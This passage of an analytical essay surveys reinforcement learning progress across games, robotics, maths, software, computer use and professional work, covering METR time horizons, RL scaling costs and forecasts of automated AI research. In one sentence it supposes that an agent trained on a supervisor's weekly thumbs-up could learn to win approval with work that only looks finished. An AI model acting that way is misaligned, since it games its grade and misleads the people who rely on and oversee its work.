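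ThinkingBox shows how much a model's result can depend on the scoring rule. On the same tasks, its trained Qwen model scores 88% if one success in 20 attempts is enough, 61% on average, and 21% if it must succeed every time. An employer who can't easily check the work cares most about the last figure. The scoring rule also changes how models rank: GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than the trained Qwen model, at 58.3%, but passes 231 tasks every time, compared with Qwen's 107.

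Even a good score on separate tasks may overstate how much of a job a model can do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) recalls a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel thinks this misses the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and each job contains hundreds of such small judgements that change from day to day. Nobody will build a training run for each of them. He accepts that it makes sense to train common skills, such as using a browser, in advance and once for everyone. His argument therefore applies to skills specific to one workplace. If each of those skills needs its own environment, training them would still be impractical even with fewer episodes per skill.

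### When the outcome takes months

Some work has a clear result that arrives far too late for ordinary RL. In his June 2026 essay, Patel gives the examples of building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. A company may take years to succeed, and nobody can found it sixteen times under the same conditions to see which decisions mattered, so the repeatability problem is far worse here than in computer use.

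Delay is less of an obstacle when the model's actions don't affect the outcome. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* is about fine-tuning models to forecast geopolitics and current affairs. A developer can ask the model about an event that has already happened but that it hasn't learned about, and score the forecast immediately. This doesn't work for a lawyer's strategy, because there is no record of how the judge would have ruled on an argument nobody made.

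Patel's alternative is for models to learn from the work they do after release. Products already do this in a limited way. The code editor Cursor keeps training the model that suggests edits, but that model learns a single objective from more than 400 million requests a day. One company's accounts department produces far less data. Within a session, a model can learn from very little data because it can read everything that has happened so far. When the session ends, that learning is lost unless something transfers it into the weights.

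One proposed way to do this is on-policy self-distillation. Suppose a model has spent a week in an accounts department and found that one supplier always sends its invoices twice.

1. A copy of the model without the week's history, the student, attempts a task from that job, such as paying the month's invoices.
2. A copy with the history, the teacher, reads the student's attempt and gives its own probabilities for each next token.
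3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In a common form, the quantity to minimise is the average over the student's own attempts y of

Σ_t D( π(· | x, y_<t) , π_old(· | h, x, y_<t) )

where x is the task, h is the week's history, y_<t is the attempt so far and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. π is the student and π_old the teacher. The student never has to memorise the history. It only has to act as if it knew about the supplier. The method also needs no final reward, and it gives a correction at every token where RL would give one score for the whole attempt.

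This training can't teach the student anything that the teacher failed to work out during the week. If the model drew the wrong lesson, training makes that lesson permanent. Patel mentions another difficulty: once the student has made a serious mistake, the teacher's advice on the rest of the attempt concerns a situation the teacher would never have got into. He thinks the teacher could probably solve this by rewriting the attempt from the mistake onwards.

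A more speculative idea is for the model to build its own simulation of the workplace and practise there, much as EfficientZero practised inside its learned model of an Atari game. Patel calls this dreaming. The model would train on any errors in the simulation, and a market or a courtroom is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

Patel sketches how these ideas might fit together by the end of 2027. RL on checkable tasks makes an agent competent enough to be useful in a real job. The agent works alongside someone for a week, the person gives a thumbs up or down, and training on the approved weeks updates the agent's weights. The agent then becomes competent at closely related work, and gradually at work further from what it already knew. RL would give deployment a starting policy that succeeds often enough to learn from, as pretraining did for RL. But a thumbs up is also a grade, and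 an agent could learn to earn it with work that only looks finished at the end of the week. Patel himself wrote in December 2025 that it might take another five to ten years for AI to learn on the job as well as people do.

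## What the cases share, and whether they predict the pace

The table below compares the seven fields, using one representative task for each. The last column covers the period from an early serious attempt at that task to strong results on it.

| Field | Practice from scratch | Practice with a prior | The prior | Cheap to repeat and check? | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games (Go) | 4.9 million games | 1.28 million games of RL, plus 30 million for the value network | 30 million human positions | Yes | 1 to 2 |
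| Video games (Minecraft, ordinary controls) | Never learned to collect logs reliably | 194,000 hours | 70,000 hours of video | Yes | 3 |
| Robots (handling objects) | 608,000 grasps, helped by a script | 600 to 1,920 attempts at folding laundry or boxes | Tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations | No | 7 |
| Mathematics (competition problems) | No known success | 5.3 million attempts | 14.8 trillion tokens | Yes | 3 |
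| Software (repairing bugs) | No known attempt | 5,000 tasks for a small open model | Text, code and imitation | Mostly | 2½ |
| Computer use (short desktop tasks) | Stalled on small web forms | Unpublished | A general text-and-image model | Only on copies | 9½ |
| Professional work (simulated offices) | No known attempt | 7,200 attempts to go from 52% to 61% | A general language model | Rarely | Not there yet |

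The gap was short where developers could easily run and check attempts and the policy already succeeded occasionally when RL began. Mathematics and software met both conditions. OpenAI could repeat and check its small web tasks in 2016, but computer use lacked a good starting policy for years. Agents passed the human success rate about a year and a half after Operator supplied one. Professional work now has a good starting policy, but developers seldom have an easy and trustworthy way to check attempts.

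AlphaGo Zero learned Go in days without human games, and the robot learned to walk in 20 minutes without pretraining, so pretraining doesn't explain every case of fast learning. Both got useful rewards from the start, because AlphaGo Zero played an equally weak opponent and the robot earned a little for every stumble forward. Early success therefore seems to matter more than pretraining, which is one of several ways to get it.

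The number of attempts is also a poor predictor of how many years the work takes. The Minecraft agent needed the equivalent of 22 years of play after pretraining, but the whole effort took about three years. Physical Intelligence's robots needed only hundreds of attempts at folding, but they came seven years after QT-Opt, because robot demonstrations are slow to collect and each attempt happens in real time.

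### Why the table is weak evidence

Seven cases are very few. Two conditions, each either met or not, give four combinations, with only one or two fields for each. The cases are also not independent. The last four rows all rely on the same kind of pretrained language model, so a single advance in pretraining could explain much of the recent progress in all four.

The length of each gap depends heavily on the starting point chosen. The table counts Go from the first deep networks for the game in late 2014, but researchers had tried smaller neural networks on it since the 1990s. It counts Minecraft from a 2019 contest in which no entrant found a diamond, and mathematics from OpenAI's release of GSM8K in 2021. Computer use would have one of the shortest gaps instead of the longest if the table counted it from Operator instead of Universe.

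Successes are also easier to find than failures. OpenAI's stalled web agents are well known partly because a later attempt worked and people involved explained why the earlier one hadn't. A company that tried RL on contract negotiation in 2024 and made no progress would have had little reason to publish the result.

The rows use different units, such as Go games, grasps and bug repairs, so they can't be compared with one another. Even within a row, developers usually changed the algorithm, the network and the controls as well as the prior. Computing and spending also grew throughout, with the most extreme example being Chu's guess of a 100,000-fold increase between OpenAI's two computer-use projects. Later fields benefited from this growth whatever their priors. The table therefore suggests what slows a field down, but it can't be used to predict a date for the next one.

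### How METR measures task length

METR uses one yardstick for many models. It gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting the curve

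P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. It follows that the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a two-hundredth. By this formula, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks.

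A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Only the tasks with mixed results would supply a learning signal in RL.

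| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | not given here |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | not given here |

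METR originally found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold growth a year. In its November 2026 update, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the working-week figure and for a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The table is consistent with this rate, since the horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours in 15 months, which is just over four doublings.

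The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that set.

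Equal doublings may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was less impressive than it looked, but GPT-5 was already past the easy stretch, so this effect can't explain the growth since then.

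### Do other fields lag behind or follow their own curves?

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same idea to nine existing benchmarks and to Tesla's self-driving software. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving doubled only about every 20 months, and METR measured it with a different method.

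If two fields have the same doubling time d, the lag between them is

lag = d × log₂(ratio of their horizons).

A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or almost two years at four months each, which is close to METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. The lag isn't constant if the doubling times differ. In the 20 months self-driving takes to double once, software with a four-month doubling time grows 32-fold, so the gap between them becomes 16 times as wide.

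The later OSWorld 2.0 scores allow a rough check on computer use. If we treat every task as having the median length of 1.6 hours and use β = 0.6, the two best strict scores, 32.0% and 41.7%, correspond to horizons of 40 and 65 minutes. METR's 2025 figures put the computer-use horizon at very roughly two minutes, so it has doubled between four and five times in about a year and a half, or about once every four months. A working week is 37 to 60 times as long as the new horizons, so on this crude estimate the gap between computer use and METR's software tasks has hardly changed.

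But the distance depends on which software work we compare computer use with. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to those two points gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, which is only two to three times the computer-use estimate but about one-eighteenth of a working week. The gap between tidy and ordinary technical work is therefore larger than the gap between ordinary technical work and computer use.

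In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) finds an even larger difference. He compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark scores implied. Another of his comparisons implies that OpenAI's 80% horizon was about 12 minutes. Calculating it from OpenAI's two success rates gives about 16 minutes, but this requires extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those it was fitted to.

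Naam himself lists the objection that some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible. If 15% are, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall, and under METR's formula this alone makes its 80% horizon about five times shorter. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of the gap in horizon length, but they don't explain slower growth unless they became more common.

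Work that depends on judgment may not have a meaningful time horizon. In METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both results measure performance at only one date, so they can't show whether judgment lags by a fixed interval or improves more slowly.

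METR ran into a similar difficulty in a 2025 study. The length of a video hardly affected how well models answered questions about it, and the price of a freelance programming job didn't significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Computer use was the only field with short horizons, and the study mostly left out management and nursing. METR adds that people may build benchmarks mainly for abilities that are about to improve, which would make steady exponential growth look more common than it is.

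### What ten thousand times more RL buys

Even if fields lag by a steady interval, all of them would slow down if RL stopped paying off. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argued in November 2025 that this was close. He used two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model, which showed scores on the AIME competition. Letting the model reason with 100 times as much computing raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Training it with 100 times as much RL raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Both lines were nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, and the RL line was half as steep. An increase from 20% to 80% would therefore take

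100² = 10,000 times as much RL computing.

Later evidence was consistent with this. On a curve that included o3, the next model, scores rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL. With roughly ten times as much RL as o1, o3 reached the same score using about a third as many tokens.

RL was nevertheless a bargain at first because it started from so little. In Ord's example, if RL takes total training computing from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, ten times as much RL adds only 9% to the bill. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by

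(1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5,

and each one after that by nearly ten. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, indicated in July 2025 that its Grok 4 model had reached that point. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much RL. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning, followed by the end of cheap gains. After that, better results would have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

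Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning useful. But it considers the evidence for the factor of 10,000 thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the original axes and the slopes are based on only a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer RL method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO with each tenfold increase in compute. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100.

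Epoch AI also found that the cost of a given ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at a third of the cost. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 to automate at first would cost $500 two years later. The savings may be smaller in practice, because small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on benchmarks and are more brittle elsewhere.

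Growth in time horizons has not visibly slowed so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that they were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of computing. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time corresponds to the same tenfold rate. The prediction hasn't failed yet, since the slowdown could still come in 2027.

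Not all of the gains have come from longer reasoning, either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on tasks it had to answer without writing out any steps. Its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had earlier predicted a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028. This result counts against Ord's fear that developers are losing the ability to turn computing power into intelligence, but not necessarily against his estimate for RL. Epoch AI doubts that RL drives this kind of improvement, and better pretraining is a natural alternative explanation. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI's jump in 2026 came largely from two years of pretraining research that produced results all at once.

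Ord's cost argument applies most strongly to fields that have already had a great deal of RL. In fields where developers have barely tried RL, the first tenfold increases still cost little. If Ord is right, progress could slow in mathematics and code while other fields catch up, provided someone can build environments for them. Epoch AI notes that developers have put much of their effort since o1 and o3 into new fields.

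### Would better environments speed up the trend?

Some observers expected large-scale RL to cause a sudden jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought a big increase in RL could plausibly bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had still sped up by around half, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically.

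A common reply was that developers had used poor environments and that good ones would still produce it. In another post a few weeks later, Greenblatt doubted this. He argued that developers had been improving their environments all along, so the existing trend already included the benefit. They would need to keep improving them just to stay on the trend.

The record since then mostly supports Greenblatt. The latest doubling time is about 110 days, so progress has sped up again, though gradually. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model to reach an eight-hour horizon, in February 2026, six months after the date in Greenblatt's fast scenario. Its horizon was two and a half times that of Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that this may not have been a real jump. Better environments probably contributed to the faster growth, but so did pretraining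 and compute, and no public data separate their effects.

The increase was gradual but still surprised careful forecasters. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. By March she considered this forecast much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November figure is near the top of her range.

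### Forecasts and the record

"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI agents that take over programming and then AI research, after which progress accelerates sharply. Agents would then spread to other kinds of work largely because of that acceleration, without developers having to build training environments for each profession. Nesov allowed for a similar possibility if AI systems began to apply RL to themselves.

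At first, progress was slower than the scenario had forecast. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025) noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. They also read it as predicting a time horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of that year, and GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. The benchmark's faulty tests partly explain the first miss, since even a perfect programmer could score only about 84%. The time horizon forecast really was too high, since Opus 4.5 barely exceeded four hours at the end of the year even at 50% success.

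The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has since changed its forecasts several times. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for code. In August, the group kept its dates nearly unchanged but looked for alternatives to METR's horizons (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They could not tell what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

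The large change came in November, after METR studied the AI company Anthropic from the inside. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 2^0.8. They calculate that this is five months ahead of "AI 2027". Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

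They now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods give somewhat different dates. Extrapolating "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives the second half of 2027. Extrapolating employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when it has to match the present speed-up, and a later date when it also has to match a slower speed-up in May.

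The strongest argument for these dates is that agency is also spreading to AI research. If agents speed up the work that produces better agents, progress will be faster than a straight-line extrapolation predicts. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's investigators also saw no clear bottleneck ahead. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit it. He attributes some of the recent speed-up to RL making progress easier rather than to extra research effort.

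Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The forecasts also extrapolate from a very recent change at a single company. Naam's data from OpenAI and Google point the other way, although some of his critics suggest that Anthropic could be ahead of them.

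Patel's forecasts of December 2025 and June 2026 concern learning on the job. He expected AI to take five to ten years to match humans at this, with an early version possible by the end of 2027. METR's horizons provide little evidence about it, because METR designs its tasks for someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire. An agent could finish week-long tasks of that kind and still be no better at a particular job after six months than on its first day. This is the strongest argument for slower spread, since people learn much of their professional skill after they are hired. However, agents may need less of that learning if they can read a company's records each time they start a task, and faster AI research could make learning on the job possible sooner than Patel expected.

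The forecasts for 2027 can soon be checked against the doubts about the models' judgment. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, and in November 2026 METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that the models designed. For AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027, it will have to become good at this kind of work within about a year.
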